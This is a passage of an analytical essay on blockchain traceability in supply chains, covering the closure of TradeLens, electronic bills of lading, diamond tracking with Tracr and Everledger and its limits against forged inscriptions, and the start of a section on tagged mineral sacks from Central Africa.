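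Carriers could also run a node, a computer that holds a full copy of the ledger and checks new entries. TradeLens called these carriers "trust anchors". MSC and CMA CGM, then the second and fourth largest lines, took on this role in October 2020, gCaptain reported. Shippers, truckers and terminals held no copy and relied on the trust anchors to check entries. A Maersk product manager defended the arrangement as faster and cheaper than giving everyone a node. Maersk and IBM also realised early that they could not run most of the nodes themselves and still call the platform neutral.

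TradeLens stored documents off the ledger. When a shipper uploaded a packing list, the file sat on a single node, and other members with permission could fetch it from there. For commercially sensitive information, the ledger held only a hash, which would expose any later change to the file. TradeLens kept the hashes indefinitely but other data only for limited periods. After a file was deleted, its hash could still confirm that a saved copy matched the original.

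A company's role determined what data it could see on TradeLens. The platform borrowed a three-level model from a United Nations trade body. A "shipment" was the sale between buyer and seller, a "consignment" was the transport of the goods, and "equipment" was the container. The seller's bank was involved in the shipment, while a port was normally involved only in the consignment. These roles set the default permissions, though according to IBM's letter, the customer paying for the transport could override them. One executive said that a company involved in 200 containers would see information about only those 200.

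Few companies would have joined without this privacy, but it also prevented rival carriers, who know a great deal about ships and ports, from contradicting one another's entries.

The tamper-evident record solved a problem that members had. The Anheuser-Busch InBev project leader said that when a company sends data through ordinary electronic messages, the recipient can alter it in its own system, "and it is happening". On TradeLens, the brewer could see who had signed a record and that nobody had changed it since.

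### Following one container

The TradeLens presentation lists which party reports each event. The table applies that list to a hypothetical container of bicycles travelling by truck and ship, and adds whether that party would normally see the goods.

| Event | Who reports it | Does the reporter see the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking requested | Shipper or its logistics firm | Perhaps |
| Booking confirmed | Carrier | No |
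| Container packed, packing list uploaded | Shipper or its logistics firm | Yes |
| Container sealed | Shipper | Yes |
| Weight and shipping instructions submitted | Shipper or its logistics firm | Perhaps |
| Container enters the port | Trucker, terminal or logistics firm | No |
| Export release | Customs | Only if officers scan or open it |
| Loaded on the ship | Terminal or carrier | No |
| Bill of lading available | Carrier | No |
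| Unloaded from the ship | Terminal or carrier | No |
| Import inspection, if any | Customs | Yes, or a scanned image |
| Container leaves the port | Terminal, trucker or logistics firm | No |
| Seal removed, container emptied | Shipper or logistics firm | Yes |

TradeLens was in a good position to record container movements. A trucker and a terminal can each report when a container came through the gate, and because their interests differ, one may contradict a false time reported by the other. An IBM vice president gave the example of a customer billed for several days of port storage, who could compare the charge with the recorded days.

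The shipper, or a logistics firm working for it, supplies the packing list, weight, seal and shipping instructions for a container. The carrier then writes its bill of lading from the same information. According to the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), a standards body founded by nine of the ten largest carriers, the shipper submits the instructions and the carrier sends back a draft for approval before issuing the bill. Because carriers receive the container closed, they commonly write on the bill that it is "said to contain" the goods.

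A buyer looking at TradeLens might find a packing list from the shipper and a bill of lading from the carrier, both describing 400 bicycles. The carrier has only repeated what the shipper declared, so the bill of lading doesn't independently confirm the contents. If the container holds scrap, every document on the platform can still be genuine, unaltered and consistent with the others.

The seal physically links the record to the container, and an intact one is decent evidence that nobody has opened the doors since the shipper closed them. It doesn't show what the shipper put inside. Customs officers can look, but an IBM consultant told Jovanovic and colleagues that officers cannot inspect everything and use data to choose their targets. Some of that data comes from the shipper's own declaration, so a convincing lie can also make an inspection less likely. The first person certain to see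 the goods may be whoever empties the container at its destination, possibly after the buyer has paid.

### Bad data and the meaning of "arrived"

The chief technology officer of Youredi, which did integration work for TradeLens, said many companies give the impression that a new interface will "somehow magically fix problems" in the old technology. It usually doesn't, because correcting bad data requires changes to several other systems that handle the data. A Maersk product manager agreed that modern interfaces would never repair problems a company had built up over 20 years.

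Even accurate entries could mislead when companies used words differently. The chief digital officer of MSC, who also chaired DCSA, said that everyone knows what an airline means when it reports that a plane has landed, but a report that a ship has arrived "means nothing". The ship may be at its berth, waiting outside the port, or in the mouth of a river with 12 hours still to go. A trucking firm that took "arrived" to mean "at the berth" could send a driver half a day too early, even if the record was accurate and permanently preserved. DCSA's work on standard definitions addressed this problem more directly than the ledger could.

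TradeLens also got less of its data directly from ports and terminals than its publicity suggested. In November 2019 it advertised data from up to 600 of them, but only 70 had connected their own systems. For the rest, it relied on data that existing members had captured. A carrier may know when a terminal unloaded its container, but the carrier's report is not independent confirmation from the terminal.

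### Growth and closure

| Date | Containers | Events | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 30 million | 1.5 billion | About 13 million |
| June 2021 | 42 million | Nearly 2.2 billion | About 20 million |
| Late 2022 | Over 70 million | Almost 4 billion | Over 36 million |

The first row comes from gCaptain and the second from Maersk's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express complete TradeLens integration* (2021). The final figures are from Ken Lyon, technology adviser at the logistics research firm Ti Insight, who had expressed doubts about the project when it began but called this level of engagement "quite impressive".

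By these counts, TradeLens recorded more than 50 events for each container but only about one document for every two containers. One document can cover several containers, so the ratio does not measure how many documents were missing from the platform. Still, the 2019 presentation names 19 kinds of document that members could share, and a consignment needs several of them. Companies seem to have used the platform much more for tracking than for replacing paperwork.

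On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) and IBM announced that they would shut down TradeLens by the end of March 2023. Rotem Hershko, who ran Maersk's platform business, said they had built a viable platform but that "full global industry collaboration" had not followed. Maersk said that without it, TradeLens could not meet the financial expectations for an independent business. The decision seems to have come quickly. TradeLens had hired a new head, Kim Spalding, earlier that year, and FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering* reports that Spalding had recently described plans for new features, wider coverage and better data.

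### Why it closed

Many people in the industry blamed Maersk's ownership. Jovanovic and colleagues heard that a common question was "Why should I join something that IBM has built for Maersk?" Maersk responded by putting its side of the project into a subsidiary, GTD Solution, with separate staff and systems, and by creating an advisory board of customers. The head of the consultancy SeaIntelligence saw no easy solution. Carriers would block one another if Maersk gave many of them a veto, as had happened at an earlier booking platform founded by seven carriers, but Maersk and IBM would alienate the other carriers if they kept control.

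In the master's thesis *Blockchain Business Model in Container Shipping*, Lin (2025), who works in the industry, argues that ownership was the root cause of TradeLens's failure. In Lin's view, Maersk could not credibly offer an "open and neutral" platform while running it for profit as the industry's largest competitor. The resulting distrust kept out the Chinese carrier COSCO and encouraged companies to form a rival network.

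A simple refusal by competitors cannot be the main cause of TradeLens's closure because, as Lyon noted, several of Maersk's biggest competitors joined. MSC and CMA CGM agreed to join in May 2019, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed within about two months. By June 2021, five of the six largest carriers had connected. Lyon also says that nobody outside knows what terms they got, and joining may have meant less than the press releases implied. Delay is a more plausible cause. Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express took about two years to go from agreement to full connection, and TradeLens announced its closure only 17 months later. Some of the delay was technical, as MSC and CMA CGM needed more than a year of work and a trial with 15 customers.

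The platform had less success with shippers and forwarders. *The closure of TradeLens*, an article in the Port of Barcelona's online magazine PierNext, quotes Andrés Garrido, head of the logistics start-up ChainGo Tech, as saying that shippers did not think better tracking was worth the extra money. Forwarders suspected that Maersk wanted to cut them out. They had some reason to, since a Maersk executive told Jovanovic and colleagues that transparency had "disruptive power" and that "the middlemen have to change their role".

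This mattered a great deal because the clients were supposed to pay. The TradeLens presentation uses "clients" for shippers, forwarders and banks, the main consumers of the service. Carriers, ports and customs authorities were "network members", who supplied data and received some in return. TradeLens recruited many network members, which gave it an impressive number of events, but too few clients.

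Some companies that supplied data were also dissatisfied. Javier Gallardo, director of Barcelona's port data system Portic, asked in the same article why anyone should provide data without similar compensation. Portic did get advance notice from TradeLens of containers coming to the port. The head of a terminal company also told Jovanovic and colleagues that one connection to TradeLens was cheaper than separate connections to 15 shippers. Some members benefited more than others, and a senior IBM consultant admitted that this made the platform hard to explain to customers.

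TradeLens was even harder to sell because several customs authorities required original documents with stamps and signatures. A shipper could pay for the platform and still have to pay a courier to deliver the paper. The platform's leaders expected applications such as an electronic bill of lading to become their main source of revenue in the long run. In November 2019, TradeLens still listed the negotiable version, which can transfer ownership of the cargo, among its future products. The revenue plan depended on carriers, banks and governments abandoning paper within a few years, which they did not do.

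Everyone cites weak revenue, though that explanation partly restates the others. Lyon thought member firms may not have paid enough, and suggested a price closer to that of a video-streaming subscription. Gallardo said customers wanted tracking but not at such a high extra cost, and thought a more traditional technology might have provided the same service for less. The blockchain may therefore have contributed to the commercial failure by raising costs, but there is little evidence for this. Lyon's account of trouble with processing speed and integration comes from online bulletin boards, and Lin lists the platform's finances among the information outsiders may be unable to obtain.

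### What Najati's interviews can support

*Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (Najati, 2025) is the main academic study of TradeLens's closure based on interviews conducted afterwards. Najati contacted about 40 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 12 of them between May 2023 and February 2024, for 25 to 60 minutes each. The 12 included logistics managers, consultants, industry analysts and two people from universities. Najati coded the transcripts and found five themes: too little engagement from the industry, poor governance, technical complexity, difficulty connecting with other systems, and an unsuitable business model.

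The study then applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom found that successful communities tend to have clear boundaries, rules that users help to write, and ways to resolve disputes. Najati concludes that TradeLens had too few of these features, and that more participation in its governance could have built trust.

This is useful evidence of what knowledgeable people believed, but it can't show how much each factor contributed. The quotations don't name the speakers or their employers, so readers can't tell who saw a decision being made and who heard about it later. The 12 of 40 people who volunteered may also differ from those who did not reply. Najati acknowledges that the sample is small, the data are mostly qualitative, and findings from a single failure may not apply elsewhere.

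The experts also disagree with one another and with other evidence. One blames the lack of a central authority, while in Najati's own analysis the problem was a model that seemed too centralised. Another says TradeLens used proprietary standards, but the company's presentation describes open interfaces and United Nations data standards. Both criticisms could be partly right, since a public standard can be difficult to connect to in practice. Settling these disagreements would require contracts, membership records and accounts.

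TradeLens most likely closed because the companies meant to pay for it saw too little benefit, partly because they still needed paper. Distrust of Maersk probably slowed its growth as well. Poor data may have made the tracking service less attractive, but nothing suggests that dishonest declarations caused the closure. False information about cargo is not one of the five themes, and Maersk did not give it as a reason. With more paying customers, TradeLens could have stayed open and kept recording whatever shippers declared.

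### GSBN and electronic bills of lading

The rival network that Lin describes is the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), whose backers include COSCO and Hapag-Lloyd, which also took part in TradeLens. Oracle supplied GSBN's technology, but Jovanovic and colleagues note that Oracle's blockchain and IBM's both used Hyperledger Fabric. The networks differed mainly in ownership and scope. Najati says a consortium of maritime companies governs GSBN without a direct profit motive. Garrido said GSBN had launched more specific products instead of trying to cover everything. One of its early services lets carriers and terminals release imported containers without exchanging paper.

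GSBN outlived TradeLens and was still active in March 2025, according to Najati. This fits the view that carriers prefer a platform they own jointly, but it is weak evidence, because Najati also calls GSBN too recent to judge, and a non-profit can survive on less revenue than Maersk and IBM wanted. Garrido offered a political explanation, that the Chinese government promoted GSBN to keep its ports out of a Western system, but admitted knowing little about how the network operates. Joint ownership also doesn't help carriers verify cargo declarations, since GSBN's carriers receive closed containers too.

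Electronic bills of lading have spread slowly since TradeLens closed. Their share rose from 1.2% in 2021 to nearly 5% in the first half of 2024, according to Global Trade Review's *eBL adoption doubles to 5% but barriers to digitisation remain, DCSA finds*. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Shipping industry pushes toward electronic bills of lading* puts it at 11% in 2025. Nine large carriers have promised to reach 100% by 2030, which now looks very ambitious.

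The need for every party to a shipment to use the same platform seems to have held back electronic bills of lading more than ignorance did. HKUST's *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (2026) analyses a 2024 survey in which about 40% of the firms that knew "a great deal" about electronic bills still used only paper, compared with 33% of firms with "some" awareness. DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) counts more than a dozen platforms and says that no bank could reasonably connect to them all. Two of them completed the first live transfer of a bill between platforms in May 2025. In June 2026, five providers adopted a common framework for such transfers, which DCSA says also works in countries that do not yet give electronic bills the same legal status as paper.

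With TradeLens, Maersk and IBM tried to gather the industry on one platform. Carriers and banks are now making separate platforms accept one another's documents instead. This should make a bill of lading harder to forge or lose, but the description of the cargo still comes from the shipper.

### When the contents do not match the documents

Shippers sometimes have strong reasons to describe cargo falsely. Dangerous goods cost more to send, carriers restrict where they can go on a ship, and some carriers refuse certain kinds. A shipper can avoid all of this by declaring a container of lithium batteries or charcoal as something harmless, but then the crew may not know what is burning if the cargo catches fire at sea.

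The National Cargo Bureau, a US non-profit that inspects cargo, reported in 2020 on an initiative that examined 500 containers. About 55% failed to comply with at least one rule, most often because the packers had not secured the cargo properly. Among containers carrying dangerous goods, about 6.5% had a false or mistaken declaration, which creates the same hazard whether or not it is deliberate. The inspectors worked at US ports and paid particular attention to dangerous goods, so these rates do not apply to container trade in general. Even so, they show that opening containers reveals errors that the documents do not.

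The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, launched a cargo screening programme in September 2025 with carriers that control most of the world's container capacity. Software from the National Cargo Bureau searches booking details for suspicious words and patterns. The carrier reviews each alert and can order a physical inspection. A shipper can still evade the software by entering a false but ordinary description. Even so, the design is sensible because it uses the records to decide which containers to open, not as proof of what is inside.

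Two cases from 2023 involved nickel, a metal valuable enough to make substitution very profitable. In February the commodity trader Trafigura announced a $577 million charge after finding that containers it had bought as nickel, and that were listed as nickel in the paperwork, held much cheaper material. It accused companies connected to the businessman Prateek Gupta of systematic fraud. Gupta denied defrauding Trafigura and argued that its own staff had devised the arrangement. Weighing the containers would not necessarily have exposed the substitution, because a shipper can load cheap metal until the total matches the declared weight.

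In March the London Metal Exchange found that bags in a Rotterdam warehouse contained stones instead of nickel. The bags backed nine of the exchange's warrants, documents that give their holder ownership of a particular lot of metal. They should have held 54 tonnes, only about 0.14% of the nickel in the exchange's warehouses, but buyers had treated these warrants as nearly beyond question. Nobody had to alter the exchange's central electronic register of warrant ownership for this to happen, and the register correctly showed who owned the bags.

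TradeLens was not at fault in either case. It tracked containers in transit, whereas the bags of stones were in a warehouse, and Trafigura blamed its suppliers. A tamper-evident copy of the documents might have helped to establish later who had declared what, but people discovered the substitutions by opening the containers and checking the weight of the bags.

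## Diamonds: Tracr and Everledger

Tracr, the diamond-tracking platform that De Beers began developing in 2018, is still operating. It holds records of more than five million rough diamonds. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a non-profit laboratory that grades diamonds, became its second owner in 2026. In JCK's *Why GIA Bought a Stake in De Beers Blockchain Program Tracr*, Tracr's new chief executive, Jillian Wolk, says a main goal is to bring in stones from other companies' mines.

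A diamond is easier to match to its record than a mango or a sealed container because a laboratory can measure the stone, and Tracr relies on such measurements. Everledger, a start-up launched in 2015, tied its records to a stone's grading report and to the report number on the stone's edge, a number that a forger can copy. Everledger collapsed in 2023, and its founder blamed an investor who failed to pay.

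### From 100 stones to five million

De Beers began a pilot in January 2018 with a small group of diamond firms, including Diacore, Rosy Blue and Venus Jewel. According to Rapaport's *De Beers Tracks 100 Stones on Blockchain*, they followed 100 high-value diamonds from the mine to the shop. Each stone had an identity number linked to its weight, colour, clarity, images and origin, and the system added data at every step. De Beers planned to open the platform to the whole industry later that year, but did not do so until 2023.

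De Beers launched Tracr more widely in May 2022, offering it to all its sightholders, the firms that buy its rough stones under long-term contracts. David Prager, then its chief brand officer, gave the fullest account of the platform in *Q&A* (Graff, 2022), an interview for the trade publication National Jeweler. He agreed that De Beers had brought the launch forward because of the war in Ukraine, since American jewellers wanted assurance about where their diamonds came from.

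De Beers had previously stated origin on its invoices, but Prager told JCK that nobody could link those claims to an individual diamond. An invoice for 200 rough stones can't show which of them became the diamond in a particular ring. Tracr gives each stone its own record.

| Date | What Tracr covered |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 high-value diamonds in the pilot |
| Early 2022 | A quarter of De Beers's rough production by value |
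| From January 2025 | All new De Beers rough of one carat or more, with the country of origin |
| May 2026 | More than 5 million rough stones, about two-thirds of De Beers's rough production by value |

The ledger's capacity does not seem to have limited this growth. Bulbulia (2022), in *De Beers introduces pioneer blockchain-backed diamond source platform at scale*, puts it at a million diamonds a week, while JCK quotes Prager as saying a million a day. Even at the lower rate, Tracr could have loaded all five million records in five weeks. Scanning the stones is slower, and Prager said De Beers would lower the minimum size as it added machines.

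Coverage also looks broader by value than by number of stones, because small diamonds are numerous and cheap. The number of registrations does not show how many owners later had a polished stone matched to its record. Mining Weekly's *De Beers, GIA enhance cooperation to strengthen consumer confidence in natural diamonds* (2023) reported that GIA would put Tracr information on its grading reports, but GIA opened that service to all clients only in April 2026, after a pilot with selected sightholders. Most of the five million stones had probably entered the ledger before then.

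### Who owns Tracr, and who owns De Beers

On 29 May 2026, GIA and De Beers announced that they had signed a definitive agreement for GIA to buy 30% of Tracr (GIA, 2026). The purchase appears to have gone through within days. National Jeweler's *GIA’s Tracr Investment Is First Step Toward Industry-Owned Platform* (2026), published five days after the announcement, describes GIA as already holding 30% and De Beers the other 70%. GIA's chief executive, Pritesh Patel, told JCK in June that "Today, GIA owns shares".

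The sale is meant to solve a problem like the one Maersk had with TradeLens. While De Beers owned all of Tracr, some people in the trade wondered whether it could see their commercial data. Wolk says De Beers never could, and each participant runs its own copy of the platform and decides who may see its information. De Beers plans to reduce its stake further as other investors join. But in June 2026 Wolk was still looking for a second mining company, so it is too early to know whether shared ownership will win over De Beers's rivals.

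The mining group Anglo American is trying to sell its 85% stake in De Beers. Botswana owns the other 15%. On 9 November 2026, Botswana's president named the Global Diamond Consortium as the winning bidder, but the parties had yet to agree binding documents, according to *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026), published that day. Under the plan, Botswana would double its holding to 30%, and Namibia and Angola would also take shares. MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026), dated 21 November, puts the implied value of the whole company at about $1.8 billion and does not indicate that the sale had closed.

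De Beers's new owners will take over a struggling business. Mckay reports that the price of its rough diamonds fell by 32% to $105 a carat in the first half of 2026, and that the company lost $113 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. De Beers kept expanding Tracr through this slump. In 2022 it charged sightholders only a small fee per diamond, so Tracr's growth does not show that it covers its costs. A new majority owner could spend less on it.

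### Why the record must start at the mine

A laboratory can often work out where a ruby or an emerald came from, but it can't do the same for a diamond. *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds* (Smith, Smit and Shirey, 2022) reviews the evidence. Most other gems form in the Earth's crust, where the rocks vary widely and leave different chemical traces. Most diamonds form 150 to 200 kilometres down, in the much more uniform mantle, and their tightly packed carbon atoms leave room for very few impurities.

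The impurities in a diamond are poor evidence of its origin. Nitrogen is the most common, but its concentrations in diamonds from different parts of the world overlap completely. The ratio of carbon isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of carbon) is no better, since a single deposit may contain the entire global range. Other elements are often present at only a few parts per trillion. Measuring them is slow and expensive and slightly damages the stone, and the results so far show no clear differences between mines.

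An expert can make an educated guess about the origin of some diamonds. The Cullinan mine in South Africa is a leading source of diamonds that contain boron, and the Argyle mine in Australia was a leading source of pink ones. But Smith and colleagues conclude that no study by any method has found a measurable feature that would reveal the origin of a diamond picked at random. Somebody therefore has to record the origin when the stone leaves the ground and keep that information with it, which is hard because the trade commonly mixes similar stones from different mines into one parcel.

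A scan can therefore help to confirm that a stone is the one De Beers registered, but not which country it came from. Some descriptions of Tracr blur this distinction. Italian Gemological Review's *De Beers’ progress on the geographic traceability of diamonds* (2025) argues that blockchain can achieve what physical markers cannot, and reports that De Beers would use AI and scanning to confirm the country of origin of rough diamonds over one carat. If Smith and colleagues are right, the scanner can't determine the country from the crystal, so it is presumably recognising a stone that somebody had already recorded as coming from Botswana, Canada, Namibia or South Africa, the four countries where De Beers mines.

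### Matching a polished stone to its rough

A diamond goes through these steps on Tracr:

1. De Beers scans the rough stone and registers it under a unique Tracr ID.
2. A sightholder buys the stone. If a cutter splits it, the pieces go through another scan.
3. The sightholder uploads details of the polished stone, such as its colour, clarity, cut and weight.
4. The owner sends the polished stone to GIA, loose, together with its 25-character Tracr ID.
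5. GIA examines the stone and compares it with the recorded rough. If they match, GIA adds the country of origin to its report.

The fifth step is the difficult one, because cutting changes a diamond so much. Smith and colleagues mention a 404.2-carat rough stone from Angola whose main polished gem weighed 163.4 carats, about 40% as much. Cutting removes most of the original surface, so a match has to rely on features inside the stone, or on whether the polished shape could have fitted inside the rough.

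GIA matched polished diamonds to their rough stones before it worked with Tracr. For its Diamond Origin Report, launched in 2019, GIA compared the "physical and spectral characteristics" of a polished stone with those of a rough stone that a client had submitted earlier. Spectral characteristics are the wavelengths of light that a stone absorbs or gives off, and they depend partly on its impurities. The impurities run through the crystal, so cutting does not remove them. GIA's *Provenance, Powered by Tracr* states that the current service will match the polished stone to its recorded rough, but not which measurements GIA uses or how often it makes a mistake.

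Suppose Tracr has a record of a 2.50-carat rough stone with a lot of nitrogen and a dark speck near one corner. Someone sends GIA a polished stone of 1.05 carats. If it has plenty of nitrogen and a similar speck in a position that fits, it is probably the same diamond. If it has almost no nitrogen, it is very probably a different one. A polished stone of 2.60 carats is certainly a different diamond, since cutting can't add weight.

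The laboratory can't require an exact match, however. Nitrogen levels can vary tenfold between the layers of a single diamond, and a standard infrared reading averages over them, so a piece from one end of the stone may give a different reading from the whole rough. Allowing for this difference makes it easier for a cheat to substitute another stone.

Error rates matter most when someone is choosing stones to deceive. The owner supplies the Tracr ID, so GIA compares the stone with one record instead of searching five million. Suppose a random wrong stone has a one in 10,000 chance of passing. An honest mix-up would almost never get through, but a dishonest dealer with 1,000 Tracr IDs for diamonds that nobody had sent to GIA could search those records for one that fit a diamond from elsewhere. The chance that at least one would fit is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. These numbers are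 invented, but they show why a test on randomly chosen stones would understate the risk of fraud.

GIA's service accepts only loose natural diamonds, so it can't check one that is already in a ring. The diamond must also be on the normal colour scale, which runs from D (colourless) to Z (light yellow or brown), and its owner must have "unlocked" its record on Tracr.

GIA has also offered an origin service based on documents since June 2022. According to the Italian Gemological Review, the client must submit a sealed parcel with the mining company's invoice and, if the stones have left their country of origin, a certificate from the Kimberley Process, an intergovernmental scheme against conflict diamonds. GIA rejects the parcel if anyone has opened it without a GIA representative present. The seal protects against substitution only while the parcel stays closed. Tracr is more practical for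 a trade in which stones pass through many hands, because GIA can check the diamond again at the end.

### What still depends on trust

Critics of Tracr argue that it depends on the data its users submit. When JCK put this to Wolk, Wolk replied that a diamond is scanned as a rough stone, again after it is split, and finally at GIA. Wolk said that "nothing is perfect" but that the process is thorough. The scans are a good answer to the worry that somebody will swap a diamond after De Beers has registered it, but they do not deal with a false entry at the start.

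If a dishonest employee slipped a diamond from elsewhere into De Beers's production before the first scan, every later scan would match the first. GIA would then print the wrong country of origin, and no laboratory test could contradict it. Buyers therefore have to trust De Beers's controls at the mine and in the sorting room. Bulbulia reports that the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, has certified De Beers's provenance claims, which gives buyers some outside assurance.

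De Beers also has a long-standing reputation to protect and mines its own stones, so it has less reason to lie about them than a trader who buys from strangers. That argument would be weaker for some of the other producers Wolk hopes to recruit, especially any that buy from many small diggers. The ledger may therefore become less reliable as more companies make the first entries.

Another gap is very small diamonds, which jewellers call melee and Prager compared to grains of sand. In 2022 Tracr accepted only rough stones of one carat (a fifth of a gram) or more, and Prager said tracking melee was technically very difficult. De Beers instead required factories to keep its small stones separate from others. GIA's 2026 announcement still gives one carat as the size above which De Beers registers everything. A ring might therefore have a fully traced central diamond surrounded by melee whose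 stated origin is only as reliable as the factory's separation of stones.

Many larger diamonds never enter Tracr either. In 2022, De Beers encouraged sightholders to use the platform but did not require them to. Prager also put De Beers's share of the world's diamonds at about a third. If that share is by value and still holds, two-thirds of it is a little over a fifth of world supply. Most diamonds would then have no Tracr record for innocent reasons, so a buyer can't treat a missing record as a warning.

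GIA's own measurements should catch many of the errors users make when they upload a polished stone's weight or grade. GIA now both checks the matches and owns part of Tracr, which benefits when more jewellers use them. It probably has a stronger incentive to protect its reputation for independence, because its wider grading business depends on it, but a check by a laboratory with no stake in Tracr would be more convincing. Wolk says other laboratories will eventually be able to put Tracr data on their reports.

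### The ban on Russian diamonds

The restrictions on Russian diamonds are a demanding test of origin claims. By the start of 2024, the G7 countries had banned direct imports. They then extended the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries, first to those of one carat or more and, from September 2024, to those of half a carat or more. In June 2026, Tracr's supporters told JCK that the sanctions had received little attention lately but were still in place.

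An importer must be able to state that a polished diamond did not come from Russia, and a customs officer can't check this by sending the stone to a laboratory. The evidence has to come from records, which a seller with a stock of cheap Russian diamonds has a reason to falsify.

A Tracr record is much better evidence than an invoice if De Beers registered the stone correctly and GIA has matched it. JCK reports that supporters see it as backup for sellers' statements about origin. Tracr's minimum size is also close to the size at which the ban begins, since a cutter who keeps half of a one-carat rough stone gets a half-carat gem.

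Tracr can help clear only De Beers's own diamonds. A diamond without a matching record might come from Russia, Angola or old jewelry, and the authorities still depend on invoices and signed statements to establish its origin. To end that dependence, governments would have to require records from every producer whose diamonds they allow.

### Everledger's method and its collapse

Leanne Kemp founded Everledger in 2015, three years before De Beers ran its pilot. At first, the company recorded details from a polished diamond's grading report on a blockchain, along with the report number laser-inscribed on the girdle, the narrow band around the stone's widest part. This was a cheaper way to begin, because Everledger could cover any diamond that a laboratory had graded, without scanners at the mine or a mining company's co-operation.

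Such a record starts after cutting, so it can't connect the polished stone to a particular piece of rough, and any statement about the mine has to come from documents. A buyer who uses the inscription to find the record is also relying on a label, although it is very small and hard to remove by accident. The measurements in the grading report give a stronger link, but only if someone measures the stone again.

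According to Startup Daily, the company also tracked goods other than diamonds, including critical minerals, wine, fashion and electric-vehicle batteries, and raised around $55 million in equity. It was still losing money in 2023 but expected to become profitable within 18 months. In Jeweller's *Australian diamond tracing tech company collapses*, Kemp explains the collapse by saying that an investor signed a binding agreement in 2022 and paid the first instalment, but never paid the second, which was due in early 2023.

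The main companies in the group then failed within weeks of one another. The Companies House record *EVERLEDGER LIMITED* shows that the UK company went into voluntary liquidation on 20 April 2023. Four days later, administrators took over the Australian company. The group's parent, Foreverhold, had liquidators appointed on 11 May, according to Jeweller. The compulsory winding-up of the UK company began on 28 June.

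Kemp told JCK during this period that "Everledger is here" and that the group had seven entities in five countries, some of which would survive. Jeweller's *That's all folks* reports that the Australian company went into liquidation owing unsecured creditors AU$19,178,371, after Kemp tried and failed to buy it for $50,000. It is less clear what became of the operations in China, Ireland, India and the United States, which Startup Daily had described as unaffected.

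None of these accounts mentions false records or customers who had stopped trusting the data. The missing investment explains why Everledger failed when it did, although a company with enough paying customers might have survived without it. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether Everledger's method of identifying diamonds worked. GIA's reports of forged inscriptions are better evidence.

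### Forged inscriptions

Criminals can sell a diamond under another stone's genuine grading report without hacking or altering any records. They find the report for a valuable natural stone, obtain a cheaper diamond of nearly the same size and quality, and engrave the report number on it. A buyer who looks up the number finds a genuine GIA report that seems to describe the stone.

GIA has been finding such stones for years. *Synthetic Diamond Fraudulently Inscribed To Match Natural Diamond Report* (2017) describes a 1.76-carat laboratory-grown diamond inscribed with the report number of a natural diamond. GIA warned in *Procedures detect counterfeit inscriptions* (2021) that these cases were increasing and described a stone that a client had submitted in Antwerp. Barrie and Eaton-Magaña, two GIA specialists, described the tests on that stone in *CVD Laboratory-Grown Diamond with Counterfeit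 GIA Inscription* (2021).

| | Diamond in the genuine report | Stone submitted in Antwerp |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.078 carats | 3.075 carats |
| Diameter | 9.33–9.38 mm | 9.39–9.41 mm |
| Depth | 5.74 mm | 5.76 mm |
| Colour grade | G | H, one grade lower |
| Clarity grade | Internally flawless | VVS2, with tiny inclusions |
| Nitrogen | High | Almost none |
| Origin | Natural | Laboratory-grown |

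The two weights differ by 0.6 milligrams. The diameters do not quite overlap, so a careful jeweller with an accurate gauge might have noticed the difference, but could easily have blamed the gauge. GIA quickly saw under a microscope that the inscription was forged, and an infrared test left no doubt that it was a different stone. The original diamond had absorbed so much light in the nitrogen region of the spectrum that it overwhelmed the detector, while the new one absorbed hardly any. The new stone also showed a strong silicon signal, a common sign of chemical vapour deposition, a way of growing diamond from gas.

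GIA crossed out the false number, inscribed a new one and marked the stone "LABORATORY-GROWN".

The fraud has continued. In January 2024, GIA (2024) responded to further reports by announcing a same-day service to check whether a diamond matches its inscribed number. *HPHT-Processed Diamonds with Counterfeit Inscriptions* (2025) describes four more stones, which clients had submitted in Dubai. Two were laboratory-grown, and two were natural diamonds treated with heat and pressure to improve their colour. Inconsistent lettering and small differences in size and colour pointed to fraud. Infrared readings again confirmed it, because all four original diamonds contained plenty of nitrogen and the substitutes did not.

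These cases are good evidence that measuring a stone can expose a false label, but not of how often it does. GIA knows only about the stones that people bring in, and a thief who sells directly to a shopper has no reason to submit one. The forgers also made the tests easier by using diamonds of a different chemical type. Someone who passed off a Russian diamond as one from Botswana would be swapping one untreated natural stone for another, and both might contain similar amounts of nitrogen. Tracr's matching has to tell such stones apart, which is harder than spotting a laboratory-grown diamond.

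The same fraud could also happen after Tracr and GIA have done their work correctly. A shopper can scan the code on a GIA report to see the diamond's Tracr ID and country of origin. But the code is on the paper, so if a dishonest jeweller has put a different stone in the ring, the scan will still bring up the genuine record. To detect the swap, the shopper would have to get the stone taken out of its setting and sent to a laboratory.

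## Minerals from Central Africa: tagged sacks and digital ledgers

A laboratory can compare a polished diamond with a scan of the rough stone, but no similar check is possible for a sack of ore once a processor has washed it and mixed it with fifty others. Buyers of ore from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Rwanda have instead relied on tagged sacks for more than a decade, and some companies added blockchains from 2018.

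The tags go on sacks of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore, known as the 3T minerals. Tantalum, which comes from coltan ore, is used in phones, laptops and cars. Armed groups in eastern DRC raise money by taxing miners and traders, so electronics companies want evidence that their purchases do not help fund a war. The main source of that evidence is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which says it covers around 3,000 mines and more than 23,000 tonnes of exports a year.

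### How a sack gets its tag

ITSCI's *Providing Support for Due Diligence to Enable Responsible Trade* sets out the procedure. Field staff visit a mine to check its security and estimate how much ore it should produce. If they approve it, ITSCI issues tags to government agents, who attach them to the sacks at the mine and record the details of each one. Processors and exporters make similar records when the ore reaches them. These logbook entries go to ITSCI's data centre, where staff look for errors and anomalies before the ore's documentation reaches a smelter.

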